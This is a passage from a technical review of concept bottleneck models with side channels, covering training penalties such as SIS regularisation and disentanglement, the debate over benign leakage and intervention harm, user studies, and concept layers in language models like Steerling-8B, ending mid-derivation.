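The usual intervention tests on CUB take their "true" concept values from a table of class-level labels, so they would probably not reveal that a model predicts tail colour from the head. Each correction supplies another value from the correct species' row, and accuracy can rise even if the model treats its concepts only as clues to which row applies. Koh and colleagues called their CUB results optimistic because they assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same concepts. A person who corrected only what the photograph showed would sometimes enter values that contradict the species' row.

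## Training methods that reduce reliance on the side channel

A stronger concept loss does not make a model use its concepts, because that loss depends on neither the side channel nor the task predictor. Researchers have therefore changed how they train the side channel. Some penalise its use or switch it off at random. Others train it separately, remove concept information from it, or link it to the concepts so that correcting a concept also changes the side channel.

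### Penalising disagreement between the two modes

Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs that get the same label in default mode and in bottleneck mode, where a value that doesn't depend on the image replaces the side channel. This share changes only in jumps, so gradient training cannot increase it directly. Their training method, SIS regularisation, compares the two modes' probabilities instead:

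total loss = task loss + λ · concept loss + β · D(p(y|x), p̄(y|x))

Here p̄ is the prediction in bottleneck mode, and D measures how far apart the two predictions are. One choice for D is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no label is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". In the earlier model with one concept, "cuckoo" had a probability of 0.90 in default mode and 0.47 in bottleneck mode, so D is 0.43. Training can close this gap by making better use of the concepts in bottleneck mode, or by weakening the side channel's effect in default mode.

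With an incomplete concept set, a strong enough penalty costs accuracy. Take the thousand photographs in which "cuckoo" applies to exactly the long-tailed birds and the beak agrees with the tail 90% of the time. Suppose that the side channel contains the tail, and that bottleneck mode labels every bird by its beak with complete certainty. For the 100 birds whose beak points to the wrong label, bottleneck mode gives the correct label a probability of 0. If default mode gives it a probability of p, the task loss and the penalty for each of these birds add up to

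−ln p + β · p

For β above 1, this sum is lowest at p = 1/β. At β = 1.5, the correct label has a probability of 0.67, so the model still predicts it. At β = 3, that probability is 0.33, so the model predicts the wrong label. Accuracy therefore falls from 100% to 90% as β passes 2, and the SIS rises from 90% to 100%.

Some exchange of this kind is unavoidable, whatever the training method. A correct label in default mode either matches the label in bottleneck mode, which is then correct too, or differs from it. So

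accuracy in default mode ≤ accuracy in bottleneck mode + (1 − SIS)

If the concepts alone allow 90% accuracy, a model with an SIS of 97% can be at most 93% accurate.

Debot and Marra trained models with twelve values of β between 0.0001 and 5. On MNIST-Addition, where the concepts are sufficient, the models with a neural task predictor could reach a high SIS and stay accurate.

On CelebA, where the concepts are incomplete, raising SIS lowered accuracy somewhat, and developers could choose how much accuracy to give up. In the pair of linear models whose weights Debot and Marra compared, the penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.19 percentage points and moved much of the total weight from the side-channel units to the concepts. But they had picked the most accurate model trained with a penalty, which may have been one with a low β, so reaching a high SIS could lower accuracy by more.

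A penalty of zero still does not guarantee that default mode uses the concepts. Suppose that the beak and the tail agreed in every photograph, and that the task predictor had learned these labels:

| | Side channel: long tail | Side channel: short tail | Side channel: constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| curved beak | cuckoo | not a cuckoo | cuckoo |
| straight beak | cuckoo | not a cuckoo | not a cuckoo |

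The model predicts from the tail in default mode and from the beak in bottleneck mode. The two modes always agree, so the SIS is 100%, even though correcting the beak score in default mode never changes the label. Debot and Marra write that minimising reliance on the side channel also makes a model use its concepts, but in this example the model uses them only in bottleneck mode.

In the experiments, the penalty made labels respond more to interventions, so the trained predictor was not entirely like this one. Developers can also avoid the problem by computing the final label in bottleneck mode whenever the two modes agree, which keeps the label the same but makes the concept scores determine it.

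### Switching the side channel off at random

CREAM, the side-channel model introduced in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, uses dropout, which disables the side channel at random during training. In the version that Debot and Marra tested, the whole side channel becomes zero for a batch of images with probability p. Averaged over many batches, the task loss is

(1 − p) · L_task(f(ĉ, z), y) + p · L_task(f(ĉ, 0), y)

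The first term still rewards the task predictor for using everything in z, while the second trains it to predict as well as it can from the concepts alone. A flexible predictor can satisfy both by relying on the tail when the side channel is on and the beak when it is off, as in the table above. Dropout therefore helps the predictor perform well in bottleneck mode but, unlike SIS regularisation, does not push its default mode to behave more like bottleneck mode.

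The results on CelebA fit this account. Debot and Marra found that dropout raised the SIS of a residual model only as far as it could without reducing accuracy, while SIS regularisation could raise it further. Similarly, CREAM hardly relies on its side channel on CUB but relies on it heavily for the clothing pictures, where the concepts are not sufficient. Dropout may not be the only reason CREAM relies so little on the side channel on CUB, since its design also restricts in advance which concepts can influence which classes.

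### Training the residual after the concepts

Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with concepts alone and add a side channel only to find out what is missing. Their model uses features h from CLIP, a frozen network that matches images with text. The score for a concept measures how closely an image's features match the features of the concept's name. A small number of vectors without names produce further scores z in the same way, and the model adds up two linear predictions:

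y = g(ĉ) + r(z)

Training makes two passes over each batch. The first trains g to predict the label from the concepts alone. The second holds g fixed and trains r and the unnamed vectors to correct the remaining errors. Because g is trained without the side channel, the side channel cannot cause the label loss to weaken the concepts' weights by making the concepts redundant.

But r can still outweigh g, as in the hybrid post-hoc models of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, so the two-part training protects the concepts' weights more than their influence on the label. When Debot and Marra applied it to a residual model on CelebA, it raised the SIS only slightly.

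Their test left out the second half of the method, which replaces the unnamed vectors with named concepts. Shang and colleagues remove one unnamed vector and add a new vector to the concepts, starting near the average of the existing ones. They then train the new vector to improve the concept-only prediction while also staying close to words in a large list of candidate nouns and adjectives:

similarity loss = 1 − average similarity to the five closest candidates

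They repeat this until no unnamed vectors remain, at which point the model has no side channel. On two sets of small photographs, the accuracies were:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc model, concepts only | 80.4% | 53.8% |
| Post-hoc model with residual | 87.6% | 66.8% |
| Shang and colleagues' model after conversion | 88.0% | 67.9% |
| Linear classifier on all CLIP features | 88.6% | 70.0% |

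Adding ten concepts on CIFAR-10 and fifteen on CIFAR-100 was enough to outperform the post-hoc models with a residual, although Shang and colleagues also started from a different list of concepts. On the bird dataset CUB, the added concepts raised accuracy from 59.9% to 62.4%, still below the 65.1% of a bottleneck trained on CUB's own concept labels and the 72.1% of a linear classifier on all the features. Shang and colleagues suggest that common words don't capture the subtle differences between species well.

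It is less certain that the new concepts match their names. In one case, the model had confused honeybees with dragonflies, and adding the concept "nectar" separated them. Nectar is rarely visible in a photograph, so the score may well respond to flowers instead. The similarity loss keeps a concept's vector near some words, but it does not require the score to be accurate for any of them. Higher accuracy does not prove that the names fit either, since Schmalwasser and colleagues got high accuracy from random concepts.

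### Removing concept information from the side channel

Correcting a concept has little effect if the side channel still contains the old value. *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola et al., 2026) uses the term "concept-residual overlap" for concept information that is repeated in the side channel. This overlap can be expressed as the mutual information I(c;z) between the concepts c and the side channel z, which is zero only if the side channel reveals nothing about the concepts. Disentanglement means training the model to reduce this overlap.

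In the first version of this work, from 2023, Zabounidis and colleagues tried a penalty on correlation:

decorrelation loss = Σ cov(cᵢ, zⱼ)²

The covariance, cov, is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. As printed, their formula leaves out the pairs in which i equals j, which match each concept with the side-channel unit of the same number. A unit could therefore copy that concept without penalty. Their code may differ from the formula.

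Even a sum over all pairs misses some overlap, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Whitening has the same limitation.

A penalty on mutual information covers such cases. Zabounidis and colleagues trained a helper network to predict the side channel from the concepts, and then compared how well its predictions fitted the side channel of the same image and that of other images:

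estimated overlap = average log q(z|c) for matching pairs − average log q(z|c) for random pairs

If the concepts reveal nothing about z, the two averages are equal. The main network learns to reduce the difference while the helper learns to detect any remaining overlap, so the penalty is only as effective as the helper is at detecting it. During training, the task predictor received the true concepts, and errors in predicting the label could change the side channel but not the concept scores.

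On CUB with species-wide labels, the information penalty made predictions depend on the concepts much more than the other methods did. The contrast was sharper on CIFAR-100, where the concept is one of 20 categories, such as "fish", and the label is one of five classes in that category. The table also includes CUB with the noisy labels for individual photographs:

| Data and side channel | Normal | True concepts | Another image's concepts | Random side channel |
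|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, none | 11% | 20% | 1% | – |
| CIFAR-100, unrestricted | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, correlation penalty | 60% | 73% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, whitened | 60% | 68% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100, information penalty | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| Birds with noisy labels, none | 47% | 37% | 2% | – |
| Birds with noisy labels, unrestricted | 76% | 77% | 74% | 2% |
| Birds with noisy labels, correlation penalty | 76% | 77% | 72% | 2% |
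| Birds with noisy labels, whitened | 77% | 79% | 74% | 2% |
| Birds with noisy labels, information penalty | 73% | 75% | 54% | 5% |

On CIFAR-100, the first three kinds of side channel apparently carried enough information to identify the class, so a wrong category hardly mattered. With the information penalty, the side channel could still distinguish the five classes within each category but not the categories themselves, so the task predictor had to use the concept. Accuracy without corrections stayed at 60%, and correcting the category raised it by 23 points instead of 12.

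Overlap also predicted the effect of corrections on this dataset. Among models with 8 to 32 side-channel units, the estimated mutual information explained 79% to 88% of the variation in accuracy after correction, while correlation explained at most 13%. On CUB, neither measure was consistently better.

The 2026 version covers CelebA, CIFAR-100, a set of animal photographs, CUB and knee x-rays. Zabounidis and colleagues report that ordinary residual models have significant overlap on these datasets. They also report that the information penalty restores reliance on the concepts and makes interventions more robust, without lowering accuracy.

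The 2023 results were less favourable on accuracy. Compared with an unrestricted side channel, the penalty lowered accuracy by three points on CUB with either kind of label and by five on the x-rays. With species-wide labels, accuracy fell to 76%, close to the 75% of a model with no side channel. The true concepts determine the species with those labels, so the side channel had probably helped mainly by compensating for mispredicted concepts, which it can hardly do without carrying concept information.

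Zabounidis and colleagues concluded that, on bird data with noisy labels, disentanglement only did harm because it made the model rely on concept values that were often wrong.

### Updating the side channel after a correction

Marcou and colleagues use the overlap between the concepts and the side channel instead of removing it. Their Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Model treats the logits of the concepts and of the side-channel units as one joint Gaussian distribution, so correcting a concept also shifts the side-channel units that vary with it.

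In the earlier example, correcting "curved beak" from a logit of −2 to 2 raised the mean of one unit from −1 to 1, because the two had a covariance of 0.5. Gaussian conditioning also makes the model a little more certain about the unit. If both variances were 1 before the correction, the unit's variance falls to

new variance = 1 − 0.5² / 1 = 0.75

With a covariance of −0.5 the mean would fall to −3, and with a covariance of zero it would stay at −1.

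The covariance in this calculation describes the uncertainty about a single photograph. Across a dataset, the predicted beak and the unit may rise and fall together because the network computes both means from the same image. But if the network's remaining uncertainty about one is unrelated to its uncertainty about the other, the covariance for each photograph is still zero, and correcting the beak leaves the old evidence in the unit. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future work encourage a stronger covariance.

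They tested the model on CUB with 22 concepts and on AwA2, a set of 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with nine concepts. The intervention loss in the table penalises wrong labels after all the concepts have been corrected:

| Model | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with hard scores | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic model without a side channel | 49.0% | 68.4% |
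| CEM | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic model, no intervention loss | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic model, with intervention loss | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9% | 76.2% |

On CUB, correcting all 22 concepts raised the full model's accuracy above 90%, higher than was possible with the true concepts alone. The full model also did better than the CEM when an expert corrected only a few concepts, which is the more realistic case.

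Learning a covariance does not seem to be enough to keep a model responsive to concept corrections. The models above had 20 side-channel units. With 500 units and no intervention loss, correcting concepts hardly changed accuracy on CUB, even though the model had learned a covariance in the same way. With the intervention loss, the model responded strongly to corrections with either 20 or 500 units.

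The model still relies on its side channel for many labels. On AwA2, the model, whose task predictor is linear, was about 16 points more accurate than a linear classifier given the true concepts. By the inequality above, its SIS is therefore at most about 84%. Marcou and colleagues tested interventions only with correct values, but on CIFAR-100 such values raised accuracy by 12 points even in a model whose predictions hardly changed when it was given wrong ones.

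### Limiting what the side channel contains or how much it is used

Disentanglement limits what the side channel can contain, and SIS regularisation limits how much that channel can change the prediction. Debot and Marra argue that disentanglement is neither sufficient nor necessary for predictions that people can trace to the concepts.

Removing the overlap between the side channel and the concepts is not sufficient, because the side channel can determine the label without repeating any concept. If tail length alone determined the species and were unrelated to beak shape, a side channel containing only tail length would have no overlap with beak shape, and the model could ignore the beak. The birds with noisy labels come close to this case. Even with the information penalty, the model identified 54% of them when given another bird's concepts, but only 5% when given a random side channel.

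Debot and Marra argue that disentanglement is not necessary, using the example of the Concept Memory Reasoner, whose side channel picks a logic rule to apply to the concepts. If the concepts determine the label, everything relevant to choosing a rule is also information about the concepts, so a fully disentangled side channel would have to pick rules at random and accuracy would collapse. They expect similar harm in other models whose simple task predictors need the side channel to combine concepts. This argument rests on the design of the models, since the experiments compared SIS regularisation with dropout and two-part training, not with disentanglement.

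The CIFAR-100 results are evidence against a strong penalty on using the side channel, because it would remove information that the task needs. The category alone allows 20% accuracy, so a model with an SIS of 90% could be right at most 30% of the time, and 60% accuracy requires an SIS of 60% or less. The information penalty left accuracy at 60% and still made the model depend on the category, since a wrong category cut accuracy to 8%.

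When the concept set is complete, penalising use of the side channel is the more direct method, because a flexible task predictor with accurate concept scores doesn't need the side channel. Results on MNIST-Addition support this. On CUB, either method would probably lose most of the gain that the side channel gets from compensating for misread concepts.

When the concept set is incomplete, the choice between the two penalties depends on what the explanation is for. A user of the disentangled CIFAR-100 model can correct "fish" and expect the label to change, but the concept does not explain why the model chose "trout" over "shark". A model with a very high SIS would have a concept explanation for nearly every label, but most of those labels would be wrong. Developers could also combine the penalties, using the first to keep the category out of the side channel and the second, with a small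 β, to discourage side-channel use that adds little accuracy.

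## The dispute over benign leakage

Penalties on the side channel discourage the model from using any information from outside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is often the wrong aim, because most realistic tasks need such information. He uses "leakage" to mean both extra information in the concept scores and information in a side channel.

He starts from the claim that real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. Even when an AI model proposes the concepts, the resulting classifiers still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. An accurate model must therefore get the missing information from the image by another route. He also assumes that users will rarely accept a large loss of accuracy in return for interpretability, so developers must either allow some leakage or give up concept models for most tasks.

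To support the assumption about users, he cites *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), which found that a system's accuracy affected trust more than its explanations did. It also found that when a system was moderately accurate, explanations that matched it poorly reduced trust, which gives developers a reason to care about faithfulness.

His main example compares two models on CUB with 22 concepts (7 of the 28 concept groups, chosen at random). An independently trained bottleneck reached 47.6% accuracy, and a hybrid model with 500 free features reached 73.3%. But missing concepts may explain only part of this difference. In Marcou and colleagues' experiments on CUB with 22 concepts, a linear classifier given the true concept values identified 84.9% of the birds. If his 22 concepts are similarly informative, the independent model fails mostly because it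 predicts them incorrectly. The free features would then help mainly by supplying information that the concept scores should have carried.

### Sufficiency and localisation

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. To state them, he splits the representation of each concept into a part that an intervention replaces, C̄ᵢ, and a residual that it leaves alone, Rᵢ. In a hybrid model, C̄ᵢ is the concept score and the side channel serves as a shared residual. The conditions are

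sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

localisation: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ)

where R stands for all the residuals together and −i for every concept except i. Sufficiency means that the residual holds everything the image reveals about the label that the concepts do not. Localisation means that the replaceable part of a concept adds as much information to the rest of the representation as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

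Take again the four equally common species that combine two beak types with two tail types, and let the beak be the only concept. Beak and tail each give one of the two bits needed to identify the species. With an accurate beak score, three possible side channels compare as follows:

| Side channel contains | What it adds to the true beak | What the beak score adds to it | Benign? |
|---|---|---|---|
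| nothing | 0 bits | 1 bit | No, because it is not sufficient |
| the tail | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes |
| the species | 1 bit | 0 bits | No, because the beak is not localised |

If the side channel contains the species, the task predictor can ignore the beak score and still be right every time. Localisation rules this out, because a predictor whose side channel contains only the tail has to use the beak score to be accurate.

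Neither condition describes what the task predictor does, and Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that no property of the representation alone can guarantee that interventions work. He presents benign leakage as necessary for a model to be both accurate and responsive to corrections.

The conditions also do not depend on which part of the photograph a score comes from. A network could compute an accurate beak score from the bird's wings and still satisfy both conditions. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be necessary when the concept set is incomplete, but they argue that nobody can judge whether it is benign without knowing where the extra information comes from and whether the scores still respond to the visible evidence.

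### The intervention loss

Developers cannot easily train for localisation directly, because information is hard to estimate for large representations. Sufficiency is easier. Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss, which is the task loss after the true values have replaced all the concept scores. For a hybrid model,

total loss = L_task(f(ĉ, z), y) + λ · L_concept(ĉ, c) + λ_int · L_task(f(c, z), y)

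In the last term, the task predictor receives the true concepts C and the residual R. The lowest average log loss it can reach is the uncertainty that remains about the label:

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

H(Y|C) depends only on the data, so the network can lower this minimum only by increasing I(Y;R|C). Because the network computes R from the image X, I(Y;R|C) cannot exceed I(Y;X|C), and the representation is sufficient when the two are equal. The proof assumes that the predictor is flexible enough to reach the minimum and that an intervention replaces only the concept part.

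In the four-species example, the lowest possible intervention loss is 1 bit if the side channel is empty and zero if it contains either the tail or the species. A loss of zero therefore does not rule out a complete bypass. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks do not learn this bypass because training favours simple solutions, and once the true beak is available, using it is simpler than encoding it again in the side channel.

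The predictor may also have a more ordinary incentive to use the concepts. A side channel sometimes misidentifies the bird, whereas the true concepts are always right, so using them lowers the loss. This incentive disappears if the side channel memorises the training images, which was a risk on SUN, a set of scenes with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class. To prevent memorisation and push the predictor towards the concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly disabled each side-channel unit with 75% probability during training.

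CEMs already use a version of this idea. During training, each concept score has a 0.25 probability of being replaced by its true value, so the predictor regularly sees corrected concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga regards these random interventions as approximating the intervention loss, and independent training as the limiting case when λ_int becomes very large.

On CUB with 22 concepts, correcting concepts did not improve accuracy in jointly trained bottlenecks with logits, in the 500-feature hybrid or in CEMs trained without random interventions. When these models were trained with the intervention loss, corrections substantially improved accuracy in all three. The loss increased the CEM's training time by about 10%. The hybrid's concept AUROC was 93.7%, almost the same as the independent model's 93.9%. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the independent model with all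 22 concepts corrected.

### A network trained without a concept loss

Espinosa Zarlenga also trained a network with no concept loss. He assigned a concept to each of 22 neurons in its second-to-last layer, which had many other neurons. To compute the intervention loss, he replaced the 22 neurons' values with the true concept values and penalised wrong labels. No term compared the neurons' own values with the concepts.

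The network's accuracy nevertheless rose as he corrected the concepts. The neurons had also come to predict their assigned concepts, with an average AUROC of 80.8%. A likely explanation is that the intervention loss trains the task predictor to treat a high value of the "curved beak" neuron, for example, as evidence for the curved-beaked species. The ordinary task loss is then lower when the encoder gives curved-beaked birds a high value.

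A model can therefore respond to corrections without a concept loss, and earlier examples showed that adding one is not enough to make it respond. The concept loss makes the scores accurate, while the intervention loss trains the task predictor to use them. Without the concept loss, the AUROC was 81%, compared with 94% for the models that had one, so a user who reads the scores still benefits from having both losses. The network also used as many concept labels as the other models, since the intervention loss needs the true values.

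### Corrections that do harm

In October 2026, Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga himself, showed that sufficiency and localisation are not enough to make corrections safe. They define intervention harm as the average task loss after correcting a set of concepts minus the average loss before. They prove that this harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

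The proof's example is easier to follow with birds. Suppose a model predicts how many grams a bird weighs above some minimum, where a curved beak adds 1 gram and a long tail adds 10. Curved and straight beaks are equally common, as are long and short tails, and beak and tail are independent. Only the beak is a concept, and its score is wrong for 1% of birds. The side channel stores whether the tail "matches" the beak score (long with curved, short with straight), rather than the tail itself. The task predictor combines this with the beak score and always recovers the tail, so its prediction is off only for the 1% of birds whose beak score is wrong, and only by 1 gram.

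A bird with a curved beak and a short tail should get a prediction of 1 gram. The score wrongly indicates a straight beak, so the side channel stores "match". The predictor infers a short tail and outputs 0 grams. An expert then corrects the beak to curved. The side channel still contains "match", so the predictor infers a long tail and outputs 11 grams. The correction increases the error from 1 gram to 10.

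Over all birds, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1. If the tail adds b grams and the score is wrong with probability p, the increase is

harm = (b² − 1) · p

which has no upper limit as b grows. Localisation holds exactly, because the beak score adds 1 bit to the side channel, just as the true beak does on its own. Sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits out of 1, and the shortfall approaches zero as p does.

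The theorem is narrower than "arbitrarily harmful" may suggest. The corrections change only the size of the errors, and the share of wrong predictions stays at 1%. The example also leaves out the intervention loss, which would favour a side channel that stores the tail directly.

But a better task predictor would not solve the problem. Given the true beak and this side channel, the tail is still uncertain in 1% of cases, and even the best predictor for corrected inputs would have an average squared error of 0.99. Only 0.08 bits of information are missing, but they concern the feature with the largest effect. The remaining error undermines the original claim that benign leakage allows a well-trained predictor to be both accurate and responsive.

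Verghese and colleagues then examined what happens when someone corrects only some of the concepts, as most people would. The intervention loss covers only the state in which every concept is correct. They therefore added a monotonic loss, which penalises any increase in an image's task loss when one more concept is corrected:

monotonic loss = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

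Training estimates this average from random sets of already corrected concepts. The monotonic loss can change the side channel and the task predictor, but not the concept scores, so the network cannot reduce the penalty by distorting those scores.

One experiment tested hybrid models with 32 free features on CUB, using 80 different sets of 50 concepts and correcting each set in the same 512 random orders. In models trained without the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. In models trained with it, the average loss fell by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss still rose above its uncorrected level at some point. Adding the monotonic loss reduced this share to 51.4% and the average size of the worst increase from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy before any corrections was about 78% in all three cases. Corrections generally did more harm with concept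 sets that left more of the label unexplained.

The percentages sound alarming partly because Verghese and colleagues count any increase above 0.00000001 as harmful. An increase of 0.0054 in the average log loss lowers the typical probability of the correct species by about 0.5%, for example from 60% to 59.7%. The drop may be much larger for individual birds, since these figures are averages over the whole test set.

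Corrections helped just as little. With the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the typical probability of the correct species by only 0.2%, whereas corrections greatly improved Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid model. Much of this difference may come from the labels. Espinosa Zarlenga used species-wide labels, while Verghese and colleagues used labels for individual photographs, which are much less informative about the species. Verghese and colleagues also gave the intervention loss a weight of 1 instead of 5.

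The absence of harm from corrections also doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. If the predictor ignores the concept scores, no correction can increase the loss, so the monotonic loss is exactly zero. Some of the drop from 91.2% to 51.4% could therefore come from models that respond less to corrections in general.

Galliamov and colleagues, who penalise leakage instead of trying to control it, report that accuracy rose with each additional group of corrected concepts. Their results show that a model can have low leakage and still improve when its concepts are corrected, but such a penalty cannot supply information that the concept set lacks.

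### From "intervenable" to "faithful"

Espinosa Zarlenga tests concept use by measuring how predictions change when someone edits the concept scores. But users mostly read predictions made from unedited scores, and these predictions may still depend largely on the side channel, as Debot and Marra warned.

An earlier experiment of Espinosa Zarlenga's own provides evidence for this. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, added random black and white specks to CUB photographs and then corrected the concepts. The table gives species accuracy with all 112 concepts in the set:

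| Model | Clean, no corrections | Clean, all corrected | Noisy, no corrections | Noisy, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly trained bottleneck | 71.0% | 98.0% | 14.4% | 98.0% |
| Post-hoc model, concepts only | 69.0% | 83.5% | 3.8% | 83.8% |
| Post-hoc model with residual | 71.8% | 88.1% | 4.3% | 50.3% |

On clean photographs, the model with a residual appears responsive because corrections raise its accuracy by 16 points. With the same corrected concepts, its accuracy is 38 points lower on noisy photographs than on clean ones. Only the residual can explain this difference. The strict bottleneck gives the same result in both cases because its task predictor receives only the corrected concepts.

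Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. Their remedy, MixCEM, shrinks the image-specific part of a concept's vectors when the model is uncertain about that concept, which happens more often with noisy images. This makes corrections more reliable, but on clean images the model still uses information the user does not see.

The hybrid model with 73.3% accuracy must also depend on its side channel for many labels. If its concept scores alone yield no more than the independent model's 47.6% accuracy, switching off the side channel would change the predicted label for at least a quarter of the birds, giving a Sidechannel Independence Score of at most about 74%.

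Espinosa Zarlenga compares the models' weights to argue that the hybrid uses concepts much as the independent model does. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, although the hybrid had 522 inputs. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the intervention loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model. The results were similar for longer and shorter lists.

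This is good evidence that the intervention loss changes how the predictor weighs the concepts. It is weaker evidence about what determines the label, because 500 small weights can outweigh five large ones. Five concepts with weights of 2 can add at most 10 points to a species' score, while 500 free features with weights of 0.1 and values of 1 would add 50. The free features also have no fixed range, so a feature with a small weight can have large values.

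With a flexible task predictor, a model could pass the usual intervention test without using its own scores. Suppose the encoder only outputs scores such as 0.1 and 0.9, while corrections set them to exactly 0 or 1. The predictor could use the scores only when they are exactly 0 or 1, and rely on the side channel otherwise. Corrections would then work perfectly, and the intervention loss could be very low. The linear predictors in these experiments cannot do this, but researchers could check other models for it by swapping the unedited scores of two photographs.

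### Are partial explanations useful?

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model which uses more than its concepts can still partly explain its predictions. Experts often give partial reasons too, and they can still correct the model in terms they understand. He argues that with an incomplete concept set, even a model without leakage offers only a partial explanation and is much less accurate.

This last claim confuses explaining a bird's species with explaining the model's prediction. A bottleneck with hard scores and a predictor trained on true concepts cannot fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, because its concept list lacks some relevant features, but it can fully explain its own prediction, which depends only on the scores. On CUB with 22 concepts, the choice is therefore between a model whose concepts fully account for its predictions, more than half of which are wrong, and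 one that is right 73% of the time but shows the user only some of the reasons. The second is probably more useful to a birdwatcher, but someone who has to check whether a medical model relies on an artefact in the scan may prefer the first.

User studies suggest that partial explanations can mislead people. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), 41 domain experts saw different explanations of the same model and decided whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Those who saw explanations that left out race and gender often trusted the model, although users found the actual model untrustworthy. They trusted it even more when the explanation also included features they wanted the model to use. The researchers designed these explanations to mislead, whereas a hybrid model's concept list leaves out features that nobody has named. But readers could easily assume that either kind of explanation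 is complete. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) examines this tendency to over-interpret what an explanation leaves unspecified.

Explanations can also make errors more convincing. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024) found that when the model was wrong, participants tended to be more confident in it if it gave more explanation. When it was right, the amount of explanation made little difference.

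The largest of these studies is more favourable to concepts. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested 705 people, who classified either emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or photographs as one of two sparrow species. Some worked alone, and others saw the model's label, the label with six concepts, or the label with concepts that they could edit. Their accuracies were:

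| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Adding concepts to the label did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either task. It did help people resist the model's mistakes on emails. People who saw concepts they could not edit correctly judged 68% of the emails the model misclassified, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did. Those who did were 86% accurate on the sparrows, significantly better than people who saw only the label, although people who chose to edit may simply have been more motivated.

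Bogani and colleagues used independently trained models without a side channel, so each prediction depended only on the six concepts. Their results show that people can benefit from a concept list in favourable conditions, but not whether a partial list is as useful. One could test this directly by giving people a hybrid model's predictions and concept scores, telling only half of them that unnamed features also affect the predictions, and comparing how often each group accepts the model's mistakes.

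## Concept layers in language models

A language model predicts text on every subject, so a list of named concepts always leaves out much of what it needs. Designers who add concept layers to these models usually include unlabelled features too, as in the hybrid image models. This makes it hard to tell how much each prediction depends on the named concepts.

Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026, is one of the largest such models, with 8 billion parameters. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents it as the first language model that can trace every token (a word or part of a word) it generates to concepts people can understand.

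### How Steerling-8B computes a token's score

At each position in a text, the main body of the network outputs a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary language model, a final linear layer turns h into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

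- The known part, k̂, comes from 33,732 labelled concepts. The network gives each concept a score kᵢ between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a learned vector Kᵢ and adds up the results.
- The discovered part, û, works the same way but uses 101,196 concepts without labels.
- The residual is whatever remains: ε = h − k̂ − û.

The final layer receives the sum of the three. Because this layer is linear, the score of a token y with weights W_y splits exactly:

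score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

The first two terms split into one contribution per concept. After a shorter second training stage, called mid-training, the model uses only the 32 highest-scoring known concepts and the 128 highest-scoring discovered concepts at each position.

Guide Labs names the discovered concepts afterwards, by looking at which tokens each vector favours. Its *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives examples such as British spellings and broken Unicode characters. Discovered concepts mostly scored 0.20 to 0.30 on a coherence measure computed from the model's own vectors, while known concepts mostly scored 0.35 to 0.45.

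The labels for the known concepts come from another AI model, which lists the concepts in each short chunk of text but doesn't mark which tokens express them. The concept loss therefore combines the token scores into one score for the chunk. If a chunk has three tokens that score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for "politeness", its combined score is 1 − 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.1 ≈ 0.93.

Four losses shape the main training run:

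| Loss | What it rewards | Part of the concept layer it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | correct tokens, predicted from the sum | discussed below |
| Concept | chunk scores that match the labels | known concepts |
| Reconstruction | û close to h minus the correct known part | discovered concepts |
| Independence | no correlation between k̂ and û | discovered concepts |

The reconstruction loss shrinks the residual by training û to supply whatever the known concepts lack. The residual can therefore become small even if the known concepts contribute almost nothing.

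### What exact attribution proves

Substituting the definition of ε into the sum gives

k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h

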